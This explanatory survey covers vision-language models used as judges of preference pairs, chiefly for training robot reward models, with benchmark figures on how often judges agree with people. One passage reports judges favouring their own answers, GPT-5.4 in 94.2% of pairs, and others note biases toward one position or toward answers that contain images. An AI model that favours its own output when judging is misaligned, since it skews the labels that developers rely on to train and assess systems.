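# Vision-language models as judges of preference data, and their reliability on unfamiliar images and tasks

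## Preference labels from a model, and the assumption behind them

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. VLMs are commonly used to caption pictures and answer questions about them, but developers now also use them to compare things. They show the model two candidates for the same task (two written answers, two generated pictures, two camera frames of a robot at work), ask which is better, and use its choices to train or rank other systems. People used to make these judgments, and a model that makes them is called a VLM judge.

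### From two camera frames to a reward

Suppose a robot arm is learning to open a drawer. In frame A, the drawer is shut and the gripper rests on the handle. In frame B, the drawer is open by a hand's width. Together with the instruction "open the drawer", the two frames form a preference pair, and the judge's recorded choice between them is the preference label. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an early and much-copied use of VLM judges in robot training, labels a pair 0 if the first frame is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if the two are equally good or impossible to compare. It discards pairs labeled −1.

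The instruction determines which frame is preferred, though it is easy to overlook here. Suppose the gripper in frame B has knocked over a cup on its way. B is still preferred if the instruction is "open the drawer", but A probably is if the instruction is "open the drawer without disturbing anything". *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for models that score outputs, makes this dependence explicit by storing each example as five items: the prompt, the two candidates, the criterion, and the candidate preferred under that criterion.

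A label says which frame is better, but a robot learning by trial and error needs a number for every frame it produces. The reward model supplies it. This is a second, usually much smaller model, trained on many preference labels to give each output a score, and the policy (the system that chooses the robot's actions) then learns to act so that the score rises. The usual bridge from labels to scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives the frames the values $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that B is preferred is

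$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_B-r_A)}}$$

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a value of 0.2 and B a value of 1.7. Then $e^{0.2}$ is about 1.22 and $e^{1.7}$ is about 5.47, so the probability that B is preferred is 5.47 / 6.70, or 0.82. This probability depends only on the difference between the two values, here 1.5, so adding ten to both would not change it. When A and B are short clips instead of single frames, each clip's value is the sum of its frames' values.

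Training penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labelled choice. The penalty is 0.20 if the judge picked B and 1.70 if it picked A. Training then shifts the two values to reduce the penalty. The size of the shift is proportional to the probability the model gave to the other choice, which is 0.18 if the judge picked B and 0.82 if it picked A. So if B really is the better frame, a wrong label on this pair shifts the values about four and a half times as much as a right one.

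The formula is the same whether a person or a model supplies the label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes the change from human to machine labels as replacing the probability that a person prefers B with the probability that an AI model does. All later steps stay the same, whether or not the two probabilities are close.

### What developers ask judges to compare

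The oldest multimodal use is comparing two written answers about the same image. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) lists captioning, visual question answering and reasoning among the tasks where VLMs already served as judges. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the typical reward model for this use as a scorer that takes an image, a prompt and a response and returns one number.

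When the preference data is for image generators, the judge compares the generated images themselves. It gets either a text prompt and two generated images, or an original photograph, an editing instruction and two edited versions. *RubricRM* (2026) trains separate reward models for generation and editing. One of its editing test sets has 3,072 human-labelled pairs covering 13 kinds of edit.

Robot frames differ from answers and generated pictures because neither candidate has to show a finished result. The judge has to decide which of two frames shows more progress on the task. The frames also come from a policy that is still learning, so early in training they mostly show aimless motion. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) aims to solve this problem. Software agents can be judged in the same way. In Motif, a 2023 system for the computer game NetHack, a text-only model compared written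 descriptions of two game states; a VLM judge could compare the screens instead. Labels for simulated robots are easier to check because the simulator records, for example, how far a drawer has moved, so a researcher can count errors without asking a person. Labels for answers and generated pictures are nearly always checked against human opinion.

### Why models replaced people

The most obvious reason to use a model for preference labels is cost. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a text preference label cost 67 cents from a human and 6 cents from GPT-4, excluding the expense of training annotators. The gap has since widened. In a passage updated for 2026, Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the cost of one human preference as a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the cost of one model preference as less than a cent.

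People are also slow to hire. According to Lambert, a typical contract for human preference data runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and a smaller one costs around half a million dollars. Much of the early material is discarded. This schedule is too slow for training a robot, because the frames worth comparing next week do not exist yet. One attempt of 500 steps yields 500 frames and 124,750 possible pairs. Nobody labels them all, but labeling even a small sample, renewed throughout training, tires people out. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) gives freedom from fatigue as one reason to use a model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for tasks that include the drawer. However, Wu and colleagues treat the cost of each model query as a serious constraint and design their method to make fewer queries.

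The practice began with text. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a language model write two replies to a harmful request, then asked a model, in multiple-choice form, which reply better satisfied one of about ten written principles. The answers became preference labels for harmlessness. They combined these with human labels for helpfulness to train a reward model, which they then used to train the assistant. People who cite this work as a precedent tend to omit that humans still supplied the helpfulness labels, and that Bai and colleagues first tested whether models could do the judging. The test used 438 comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, 217 of which they wrote because models already scored well over 90% on the older ones.

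Within a few years the approach had spread to images and video. *PlaylistEval* (2026) describes using a strong model to score another model's output as the standard scalable proxy for human preference. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses VLM labels in its experiments, following the precedent of RL-VLM-F.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. Ten people who misjudge the drawer will do so in different ways, and with enough labels their mistakes partly cancel. A model that mistakes the shadow under a closed drawer for an opening will do so every time the shadow appears, so collecting more of its labels repeats the mistake.

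### The assumption, as written and in parts

Unusually, RL-VLM-F has a section headed "Assumptions", which lists three. The first is that the models have been "trained on diverse text and image corpora, enabling them to generalize well" and to reason across environments and tasks. The second is that they can process several images at once and compare them. The third is that the method is meant for tasks where one image, or a sequence of images, is enough to tell how good a state is. Wang and colleagues consider large pretrained models such as Gemini and GPT-4 Vision to meet these conditions. Gemini-Pro was an exception in their own experiments, where it did poorly on images of cloth folding and they switched to GPT-4V for that task.

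Wu and colleagues used the same reasoning in October 2026, writing that VLMs can naturally serve as preference oracles because they encode extensive world knowledge and connect language to images robustly. Yet when they started from the RL-VLM-F prompt, they found two systematic faults. The judge tended to favour the later candidate, and it attributed features of one image to the other. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) limits each side of a comparison to a single frame, on the grounds that VLM reasoning over several images or video is still less reliable in complex scenes. So the condition about comparing images is less secure than it looks. The condition about visibility depends more on the task than on the model, and a developer can often check it by thinking about what a frame would show. For example, a frame shows how far a drawer is open but not how hard the robot pulled the handle.

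That leaves the step from diverse training to good judgement anywhere, which carries most of the weight and is too broad to test as it stands. It breaks into four claims, each of which can be false while the others are true:

1. The model picks up the detail on which the comparison turns (the drawer in B is two centimetres out, and in A it is shut).
2. It has the right idea of what counts as good (further out is better, and the position of the arm is irrelevant).
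3. It chooses by that idea, and not by the order of the frames or some other feature.
4. It does all this on material unlike what it was trained on.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) shows how VLM judges can miss details. It compares two ways to get better pictures from an image generator, which are training it further with reinforcement learning and drawing many pictures and having a VLM pick the best. On prompts about the position of objects, people put the trained generator ahead by 37 and 39 points in two separate checks. A VLM judge with 8 billion parameters put it ahead by only 6.3 and 10.1 points, because it passed many of the wrong pictures that the VLM picker had chosen. With a judge of the same size from another model family, the lead was 16.5 points both times. These judges are small, and the test is hard because the pictures had already got past one VLM. But training against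 a judge creates the same situation, because it pushes the policy toward whatever the judge accepts.

A judge can also be good at finding faults without basing its choices on them. *VIABLE* (2026) tests judges on answers meant for visually impaired people. GPT-5.4 was the best judge at diagnosing faults in answers, but it chose its own answer over the benchmark's reference answer in 94.2% of pairs, after a correction for the order of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose its own in 73.3%. Some of those choices may be defensible if the reference answer was not always better, but it would have to be worse in nearly every pair to justify GPT-5.4's rate.

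A result often does not show which claim failed. *VA-Judger* (2026) presents a reward model for generated video with sound. In its pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 60% of 200 hard pairs, meaning pairs of similar overall quality, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini may have missed the subtle differences, or noticed them and weighed them differently from the annotators. Because of this result, people labelled all 9,146 of the hard pairs.

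### Unfamiliar in what respect

The claim about unfamiliar material should be divided further, because a preference pair can be unfamiliar in its images, its task or its standard of quality.

Unfamiliar images are the obvious case. In an infrared image of a drawer, open is still better than shut, but the pixels are unlike those of ordinary photographs. Even standard robot benchmarks can include unfamiliar images. For the drawer task, Wang and colleagues made the robot transparent so that the judge would focus on the object. The drawer therefore appears to slide open with nothing pulling it, and probably few web pages contain such an image.

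A task can be unfamiliar to a model even when the images are ordinary. Captions on the web mostly name what a picture contains and seldom record which of two nearly identical frames shows a job closer to completion.

The standard for a good result can also be unfamiliar, even when the images are ordinary and the task is easy to understand. A workshop might want the drawer open exactly ten centimetres, because anything wider blocks an aisle. A judge that applies the everyday assumption that wider is better will be wrong on every pair where both openings exceed ten centimetres. Answers for blind users are a real example. These users cannot check an answer against the picture, so a confident guess that a sighted person would dismiss becomes a serious fault.

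Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) test VLMs on out-of-distribution data (data unlike what a model was trained on) in *OODBench*. They distinguish covariate shift, where the images change but the correct label for a given image does not, from semantic shift, where the categories themselves are new. Infrared images of drawers are an example of covariate shift. The ten-centimetre rule is neither kind, because it changes the correct label for a given pair while the images and possible labels stay the same. Lin and colleagues also argue that, for models trained on open-ended web data, whether a category is new is a poor test of whether data is out-of-distribution. They look instead for things that training probably covered thinly, such as objects incidental to a scene or objects in an odd form, and report that current VLMs do notably worse on these even when the category is common.

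Outsiders can say little more than "probably" about what a model was trained on, because the developers of most leading models don't disclose their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found eight companies that met none of its five indicators on training data, one of which covers the mix of domains. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, applied a set of that index's indicators to 41 releases of text and base models. None of the 27 with downloadable weights but limited access to data and code disclosed its domain mix to the required standard, and only three of the 14 more fully open ones did.

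European law has improved this less than one might hope. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty to publish a summary of training content has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have two more years to comply. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, describes the image data as static visual information "including photography, diagrams, and illustrations". That description doesn't show whether the training data included simulated robot arms or chest X-rays. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab, a research group that grades these summaries, reported finding 39 by August 2026 and believed 20 more were missing. The typical grade for usefulness was between C-minus and D.

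When a paper describes material as outside a model's pretraining domain (the kinds of image, text and task common in its training data), that is usually an inference, and it can be wrong in either direction. *RECIPE* (2026), on planning from instructional videos, tested two closed models on seven public datasets. Both scored notably higher on the datasets meant to be unfamiliar than on those meant to be familiar, the reverse of the pattern in the paper's own models. The closed models may have been trained on the supposedly unfamiliar datasets, but the paper says outsiders cannot verify this. Lin and colleagues had somewhat better evidence for open models, because they could compare their images with the published training data, and they found negligible overlap. For closed models, their only evidence was a drop in scores, which can also occur when questions are merely difficult.

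## Asking a vision-language model which of two is better

Most later work with VLM judges in robotics copies the labelling procedure of RL-VLM-F or changes one part of it. In RL-VLM-F, Wang and colleagues used one prompt template for every task, so a new task needs only a new description of the goal, such as "to open the drawer".

### The labelling loop

The policy and the reward model both start with random settings. For the drawer task, training then repeats these steps:

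1. The simulated robot acts under its current policy, and the program saves a camera image of each step.
2. Every 4,000 steps, the program draws 40 random pairs from the saved images.
3. For each pair, the VLM receives both images, the goal and three questions: what does the first image show, what does the second show, and do they differ in how well they achieve the goal? It answers in free text.
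4. The VLM then receives the questions and its own answer, without the images, and has to reply 0 or 1 for the better image, or −1 if it is unsure or sees no difference.
5. The program drops the pairs labelled −1 and adds the rest to the labels from earlier rounds.
6. The reward model trains on all of these labels, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
7. The program recalculates the reward of every past step with the updated reward model, and the policy learns from the new values.

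The recalculation matters because the policy learns from old experience as well as new. An earlier version of the reward model, trained on fewer labels, scored the old steps, so without recalculation the policy would keep learning from that version's mistakes.

The drawer task allowed up to 20,000 queries. The judge and the reward model work from images, but the policy gets the exact positions of the gripper and the drawer from the simulator. The experiments therefore test whether a VLM's choices can produce a usable reward, but not whether a robot could learn the task from camera images alone.

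### Seven simulated tasks

Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks. One is balancing a pole on a cart, a classic control problem. Three come from MetaWorld, a benchmark of tabletop tasks for a robot arm: opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole. The other three involve soft materials or liquid: folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling it.

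They compared it with other ways of getting a reward from a pretrained model. One had the same VLM score each image from 0 to 1, then trained a reward model to predict the scores. Another used CLIP or BLIP-2, which turn images and text into lists of numbers, and rewarded the robot when the image closely matched the goal description. RoboCLIP, which they ran only on the MetaWorld tasks, does the same with video. As an upper limit, they also trained on labels computed from each benchmark's own reward function, keeping everything else the same.

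RL-VLM-F beat all the other methods based on pretrained models on all seven tasks. The CLIP and BLIP-2 methods solved only the pole task. Compared with using labels from the true reward, RL-VLM-F did as well or better on six tasks and worse on cloth folding. It did better on sweeping the cube, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the benchmark's reward function also rewards grasping the cube, which the task does not require. If they are right, some of the VLM labels counted as errors on that task may be reasonable.

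To measure label accuracy, they sorted pairs into ten groups by the difference in task progress between the two images. On every task the VLM was right more often than wrong. As the difference grew, correct labels became more common, and both errors and −1 replies became rarer. The trend was clearest for the pole, drawer and ball tasks.

*VLM-AR3L* later reported accuracy on 100 pairs per task for all of these tasks except cloth folding. Gemini-2.0-Flash scored between 70% (water) and 91% (pole), while several small open models stayed at or near 50% on most tasks. Wu and colleagues varied the gap between frames taken from a demonstration of each task. Averaged over five open models, labels were 61.5% correct for frames up to five steps apart and 97.1% for frames 11 to 20 steps apart, excluding pairs on which the models made no choice. However, frames from a demonstration move steadily toward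 the goal, unlike those from a half-trained policy.

So the reward is probably learned mostly from the easy pairs. Random sampling helps supply them, because the saved images cover all of training and many pairs compare an early failure with a later success. The learned reward is still rough, and it rose and fell many times during a perfect run. It usually peaked where the task was most complete, with sweeping the cube as the exception.

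### Fitting the task to the judge

These results depended on several choices about the setup. Wang and colleagues switched to GPT-4V for cloth folding, where usage limits kept the budget to 500 queries, and made the robot transparent. In the MetaWorld tasks, they also moved the camera so that the object was near the centre of the image, and started the gripper close to the object.

The switch from Gemini-Pro to GPT-4V is evidence against the assumption that diverse pretraining is enough. Both models had diverse pretraining, so that alone would not have predicted that only GPT-4V could judge a folded cloth. Wang and colleagues could see Gemini-Pro's failure because the simulator measures how well the cloth is folded. A developer without such a measure would have trained a whole policy before noticing a problem, and might then have blamed the policy.

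The changes to the images are more defensible. Most of the competing methods got the same images, and a developer is free to choose a good camera angle. But the results are then for scenes prepared for the judge, which supports a narrower claim than that the method generalizes across environments. Nobody can make a real robot's arm transparent. Wang and colleagues suggest using another model to paint the arm out of the image, but that model could make errors.

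In 2026, Katkuri and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but they still kept the robot transparent and needed repeated trials with different camera settings. Their judge was sensitive to the camera view and performed poorly on scenes that involved grasping, which limited them to three tasks.

Results from reruns of RL-VLM-F also vary widely. The success rate for opening the drawer was 100% in *VLM-AR3L*, 92% for Katkuri and colleagues, and 33.9% for Wu and colleagues, who used the open model InternVL3-78B as the judge. For closing a door, however, Katkuri and colleagues reported 39% and Wu and colleagues 95.7%. The reruns used different judges, query budgets and training lengths, so it is hard to attribute the variation to any one of these. In *VLM-AR3L*, the method's success rate was 100% on the six older tasks but only 29% to 53% on four tasks in the video game Minecraft. Even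 training on a hand-written reward succeeded only 38% to 67% of the time on three of those four, so the judge may not be the only cause of the lower scores.

### Pairs, ratings and rankings

The main argument for using pairs is that comparing two items is easier than scoring each one. Judges of other kinds of material also tend to rank better than they score. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, raw scores did worse than pairs on every task. On the drawer task, most of the scores were 0, so the reward model kept its error low by predicting 0 for everything.

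Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, argue for returning to judging one candidate at a time. Their method, ERL-VLM, shows Gemini-1.5-Pro a single image or clip and asks for a rating such as bad, average or good. They object that a choice between two candidates conveys little and that a pair doubles the input. Citing earlier work by Guan and colleagues, they add that when both candidates fail or both succeed, a VLM often invents a reason to prefer one. Allowing the answer −1 reduces this problem, but a query answered that way yields no usable feedback. With ratings, if the task is to open a drawer, two images of shut drawers can both be rated bad, and both ratings are usable.

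They compared the methods on three MetaWorld tasks and four types of household chore in ALFRED, a simulator in which a robot follows written instructions. With the same number of queries, ERL-VLM beat the alternatives on six of the seven tasks. RL-VLM-F did about as well on the drawer task but almost completely failed at the chores. However, the comparison favours ratings more than it seems to, because each rating query on the chores produced a rating for every step of a clip, while each pair query produced only one choice between two clips. This left RL-VLM-F with only about 75 labels per chore.

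Ratings also have a problem that pairs mostly avoid, which is that nearly everything is bad early in training, so a reward model can do well by always predicting "bad". Luu and colleagues included every rating class in each training batch and gave rare classes more weight. They also used a training loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels, which helped most. Wang and colleagues' drawer scores seem to have collapsed in the same way, so their result may be due as much to how they trained on the scores as to the scores themselves.

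Luu and colleagues tried ratings with two, three and four classes on two tasks, and four classes worked worst on both. Two worked best for the cube task, because the cube is either in the hole or not, and three worked best for the drawer task. But coarse ratings don't rank states within the same class. If a drawer open by two centimetres and one open by six are both rated average, the ratings don't show that the second is better. A pair query can separate them if the judge detects the difference, but its labels are least accurate when the difference is small.

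Katkuri and colleagues extended the comparison in the other direction, asking for a ranking of three, four or five images at once. The Plackett–Luce formula, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the candidates, then the best of those left, and so on. For three frames ranked B, C, A, the probability is

$$P(B \succ C \succ A) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}} \times \frac{e^{r_C}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_C}}$$

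Suppose A and B keep their earlier values of 0.2 and 1.7, and frame C, with the drawer slightly open, has a value of 1.0. The first factor is 0.58 and the second 0.69, so the ranking has a probability of 0.40.

A ranking of four images takes one call and contains six pairwise comparisons, while RL-VLM-F needs two calls for one comparison. With four queries per round for each method, ranking four images gave success rates of 86% on the drawer task, 48% on the door task and 41% on the button-pressing task, compared with 92%, 39% and 28% for RL-VLM-F. These are averages of five runs, and the standard errors on the door and button tasks were 12 to 19 points, so the differences are weak evidence that either method is better. The saving in calls is more certain, but success fell when calls were cut further. With one ranking of three images per round, the drawer task took 182 calls, compared with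 1,456 for RL-VLM-F, but average success fell to 49%, and single runs ranged from 0% to 85%.

Some reward models from 2026 use both ratings and comparisons. According to *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), Robo-Reward trains a VLM to rate a whole attempt's progress from 1 to 5, and Robometer adds comparisons between attempts during training.

### One call or two

Wang and colleagues tested their two-stage prompt against a direct prompt that asked for the label straight away. The direct prompt led to lower success on three of four tasks. Katkuri and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5.6 Luna and found that the two-stage prompt helped much less. Asking directly gave 89% on the drawer, 39% on the door and 38% on the button, close to or above the two-stage results with half as many calls.

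These tests change both the number of calls and whether the model writes an analysis before it chooses, but the two can be separated. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, a small VLM describes what the images have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal, then gives its label, all in one reply. This saves a call, and the model can still see the images when it decides. In RL-VLM-F, the second call uses only text, so if the analysis omits that the drawer is two centimetres open, the label cannot take it into account. The single reply may give less accurate labels, but the method can tolerate this because it adds the judge's signal to a true reward for finishing the task and does not rely on the judge to define success.

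Wu and colleagues' judge had mixed up features of the two images, so they had it analyse each image separately before comparing them, and told it to be cautious about choosing. They report that this made learning possible where the original prompt had failed. Describing each image separately is therefore worth trying when a judge's analyses attribute features to the wrong image. With current models, there is less reason to add a second call that only extracts the label.

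### Single frames and clips

Using one frame per candidate takes little compute, and the judge doesn't have to process many images. But a single frame doesn't show movement, so a half-open drawer looks the same whether the robot is opening or closing it.

In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) introduced PLARE, which compares candidates using the first, middle and last frames of a short clip of each. They found that a single frame did not represent the robot's behaviour well enough, while about 30 frames made queries much slower. PLARE trains the policy directly, without a reward model, to make the actions in preferred clips more likely. On four MetaWorld tasks it averaged 70.0% success, compared with 61.7% for RL-VLM-F trained on the same three-frame labels and 78.3% for direct training on true labels. The gain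 over RL-VLM-F therefore comes from the training method, not the extra frames. The vision-language model's labels were about 70% correct on three tasks and 81% on the fourth.

In the ERL-VLM experiments, the judge needed only one image for simple goals like the drawer task. For household chores, it received a sequence of images and the robot's actions between them, because an instruction such as cooling an egg in the fridge involves several stages that no single image shows.

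For some tasks, adding frames to the query would not be enough, because the reward itself has to depend on movement. In a toy task from *VLM-AR3L*, an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a ring. No position on the ring is better than any other, so a reward model that scored single frames failed, while one that compared the current frame with an earlier one succeeded.

### Whether to allow ties

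If the judge has to choose, every pair gets a label, even a pair of identical shut drawers. Allowing it to answer −1 keeps many of those guesses out of the training data, but can leave a large share of queries without a usable label. On the drawer task, Wu and colleagues' judge returned −1 for 55.5% of randomly chosen pairs, leaving 729 usable labels from 1,640 queries. They then trained a small model to predict which pairs the judge would label, and favored those pairs when choosing queries. The share of −1 answers fell to 29.6%, and the robot reached the same success rate in 9.1 hours instead of 13.6.

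In RL-VLM-F, the label −1 is used both when two frames are equally good and when the judge cannot tell which is better. Equally good frames are useful for training because their rewards should be equal, but a pair the judge cannot decide provides no information. The PLARE experiments suggest dropping both kinds. Luu and colleagues trained once with ties counted as equal preferences and once without them. Dropping ties raised success on all four tasks, by 1.4 to 5.2 points. The largest gain was on sliding a plate, where the judge had called 35.5% of pairs equal. The gains are small compared with the variation between runs, but they are consistent across tasks, and dropping ties is also simpler.

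### On real robots

*Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was the first real-robot version. It used 485 recorded attempts by a robot to pull a sleeve up a person's arm, some of which failed, instead of letting the robot learn by trial and error. GPT-4o labelled 4,000 random pairs of images using the RL-VLM-F prompts. The reward model and the policy then learned from three-dimensional scans of the same scenes.

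They tested the policy with three garments, five times each, on two arms that were not in the recordings. On a manikin, it covered about 90% of the arm on average, as did a policy trained to imitate the recordings. On a second robot's arm, shaped quite unlike a person's, it covered 83%, compared with 32% for the imitation policy. GPT-4o, the judge, had labelled only images of real people, so the result on the robot's arm is evidence of how well the reward model and the policy handle unfamiliar material, not of how well the judge does.

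In their simulated tests, the value of the labels depended on the recordings. With recordings of random movements, the method opened the drawer 91% of the time, compared with 19% when every step got the same reward. With recordings from a half-trained policy, the rates were 85% and 84%. A method can therefore do well on good recordings even if the judge's labels contribute nothing.

Venkataraman and colleagues also list the errors they saw in the dressing labels. From some camera angles, GPT-4o missed that the robot was holding the garment and judged the person to be already dressed. It once reported a hanger that was not there. Its labels were often wrong early in an attempt, because the cloth had barely moved. Comparisons between neighbouring frames also gave noisy labels, so they compared only frames separated by a minimum time.

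Both 2025 methods were also tested on a real robot arm, again with recorded data. For PLARE, Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of clips for each of two tasks, picking up a banana and opening a drawer. Over ten trials per task, PLARE succeeded most often, RL-VLM-F also learned usable policies, and the CLIP reward failed completely. For ERL-VLM, Luu and colleagues used 50 demonstrations for each of three tasks. On the drawer task, their method succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 37% for a reward given only at the end of each demonstration and 23% for imitation.

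In 2026, Wu and colleagues ran the whole loop on a physical robot. It learned to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball, with 500 to 720 comparisons per task from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. A person put the objects back after every attempt. Wu and colleagues report how many steps the policy took to settle, but they give no success rates and don't compare their method with another. A reward program written by a VLM also guided the early exploration. It is therefore unclear how much the preference labels contributed. In preliminary simulated tests by Katkuri and colleagues, the same model produced no successful policy, even for moving the arm to a target. Their prompt, their random choice of pairs or the lack of a guiding reward could each explain the difference.

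## How far judges agree with people on familiar material

In simulated robot tasks, Gemini models gave the right label for roughly 70% to 90% of pairs. That range is hard to interpret without knowing how similar judges do on material their training covered well. Matching people on 75% of pairs of robot frames would be a large drop for a judge that matches them on 95% of pairs of answers about holiday photographs, but if it matches them on only 75% of those too, the robot frames may not be the problem. Several benchmarks built from photographs, charts, exam questions and generated pictures allow this comparison, although their figures differ. Unless stated otherwise, the judge chooses between two candidates, so guessing would give about 50%.

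### The first benchmarks

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) had six VLMs respond to images and instructions from 14 existing datasets, covering tasks such as captioning, mathematics and reading charts. Six of the authors then scored single answers, chose between pairs and ranked larger sets. GPT-4V, the best judge, matched the authors' choices on 77.3% of pairs when ties were excluded, and on 63.6% when a tie was a possible answer. It was worse at scoring answers from 1 to 5, where its scores had a correlation of only 0.49 with the authors' scores. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

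The 77.3% averages agreement rates that range from 65% on science questions to 92% on AI-generated images. It is also weak evidence that GPT-4V used the images. On a sample of at most 425 pairs with the images removed, GPT-4V still matched 86.8% of the choices when ties were excluded. With ties allowed, removing the images lowered its agreement to 49.1%, so the images did matter, but in many pairs the better answer must have been recognisable from the text alone.

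For *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) looked for hard pairs by running four small VLMs on existing preference datasets and keeping only the pairs that all four consistently got wrong. Five of the authors then checked these and removed any with wrong or ambiguous labels, which left 932. Another 318 pairs come from exam and mathematics questions, with labels that GPT-4o drafted and authors verified. GPT-4o was right on 65.8% of the full set and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 67.2%. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 28.3%, far below chance, but it was one of the four models used to select the hard pairs.

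Gemini models scored above 95% on randomly chosen pairs from the same mix of tasks. Some labels in the source datasets came from other models, so this isn't purely agreement with people. Still, how the pairs were selected changed the same judges' scores by more than 25 points.

In January 2025, *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) presented a reward model with 7 billion parameters that averaged 70.0% on the hard pairs, with the benchmark's three categories weighted equally. Gemini 1.5 Pro had averaged 62.5%. However, the new model was trained specifically to score answers, so its result is weak evidence of how well general-purpose VLMs judge.

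*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs in six categories and did not select for pairs that judges get wrong. For most long answers, three paid experts assessed each pair and the majority decided the label. Labels for short questions, code and safety tests came from existing answer keys, so people checked 2,421 of the pairs, fewer than half.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, at 72.0%, but results again varied widely by type of task. The best judges reached 87% on short questions about an image, where one answer was correct and the other was a wrong option or number. On long answers to general requests, no judge scored above 64% at telling a correct answer from one with a major error. When both answers were correct or both were wrong, the best judge agreed with people's preference 69% of the time. Developers usually need preference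 labels for long answers, so the lower figures are more relevant to them. People also found long answers hard to judge. Even after Yasunaga and colleagues improved the instructions, all three experts agreed about correctness only 75% of the time.

### Newer judges and a human baseline

Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*: generating images from text, editing images, producing answers that mix text and images, and reasoning about images. For the three generation tasks, they had nine VLMs judge every candidate pair in both orders and discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three paid annotators, who didn't know which model had produced which candidate, then compared the remaining pairs on a seven-point scale. Hu and colleagues also discarded pairs with widely differing ratings, an average near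 the midpoint or a tied vote, which left about half of the annotated pairs.

The reasoning pairs were built differently. In each pair, the preferred answer was correct, and all three annotators had accepted its reasoning. The other answer was either wrong or had reasoning that all three had rejected.

The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label, counting both orders of each pair.

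| Judge | Text to image | Image editing | Mixed text and images | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4 | 61.7 | 61.5 | 54.6 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest judge tested, scored between 74% and 80% depending on the task. Models released since then would probably do better on the same pairs. Small open models are much weaker. Qwen3-VL-8B, which Wu and colleagues used to label comparisons on a real robot, is not far above chance on these pairs.

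Hu and colleagues report human accuracy above 90%, and their annotators agreed with one another 95.6% of the time on the generation tasks. The agreement figure covers only the pairs left after contentious ones were removed, and people would have agreed less on the full set. The filtering also removed the pairs that were easy for nearly every VLM, so the gap of 15 points or more between Gemini 3 Pro and people is wider than it would be on unfiltered pairs. But the judges' errors on the remaining pairs are hard to attribute to differences of taste, because the annotators mostly agreed on the answer.

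A judge's score depends heavily on which pairs it is tested on. GPT-4o scored 71.5% on Multimodal RewardBench, 65.8% on VL-RewardBench and 59.7% on Multimodal RewardBench 2. A judge's own accuracy on familiar pairs of similar difficulty is therefore a better baseline than a published average for measuring how much accuracy it loses on unfamiliar images.

Difficulty depends partly on where the candidates come from. Judges' agreement with people was up to 12 points lower when the same model had produced both candidates. This is a problem for training, where both candidates often come from one model or policy. The source of the prompts also matters. In the conference supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026), agreement on image generation ranges from 47% to 66% for prompts from WISE, while the top models reach 73% to 74% on prompts from another source.

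Some errors are also systematic. On the reasoning task, judges strongly favoured answers that contained images. Their accuracy was 28 to 49 points higher when the annotators had preferred an answer with an image than when they had preferred a text-only answer.

### The case for trusting judges

Several groups that used VLM judges in 2026 also compared them with people, and some found close agreement. *VIF-Bench* (Oshima, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026) tested image generators on requests that combine reference pictures with drawn instructions, such as boxes for the position of objects and arrows for the wind. Judges scored each result from 1 to 10 on six criteria. On 168 images, GPT-5's average scores correlated with people's at 0.78, and people's scores correlated with each other at 0.80. On whether the picture followed the drawn instructions, GPT-5 agreed with people about as closely as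 they agreed with each other (0.76 compared with 0.75). This result is more encouraging because following boxes and arrows is not an everyday task.

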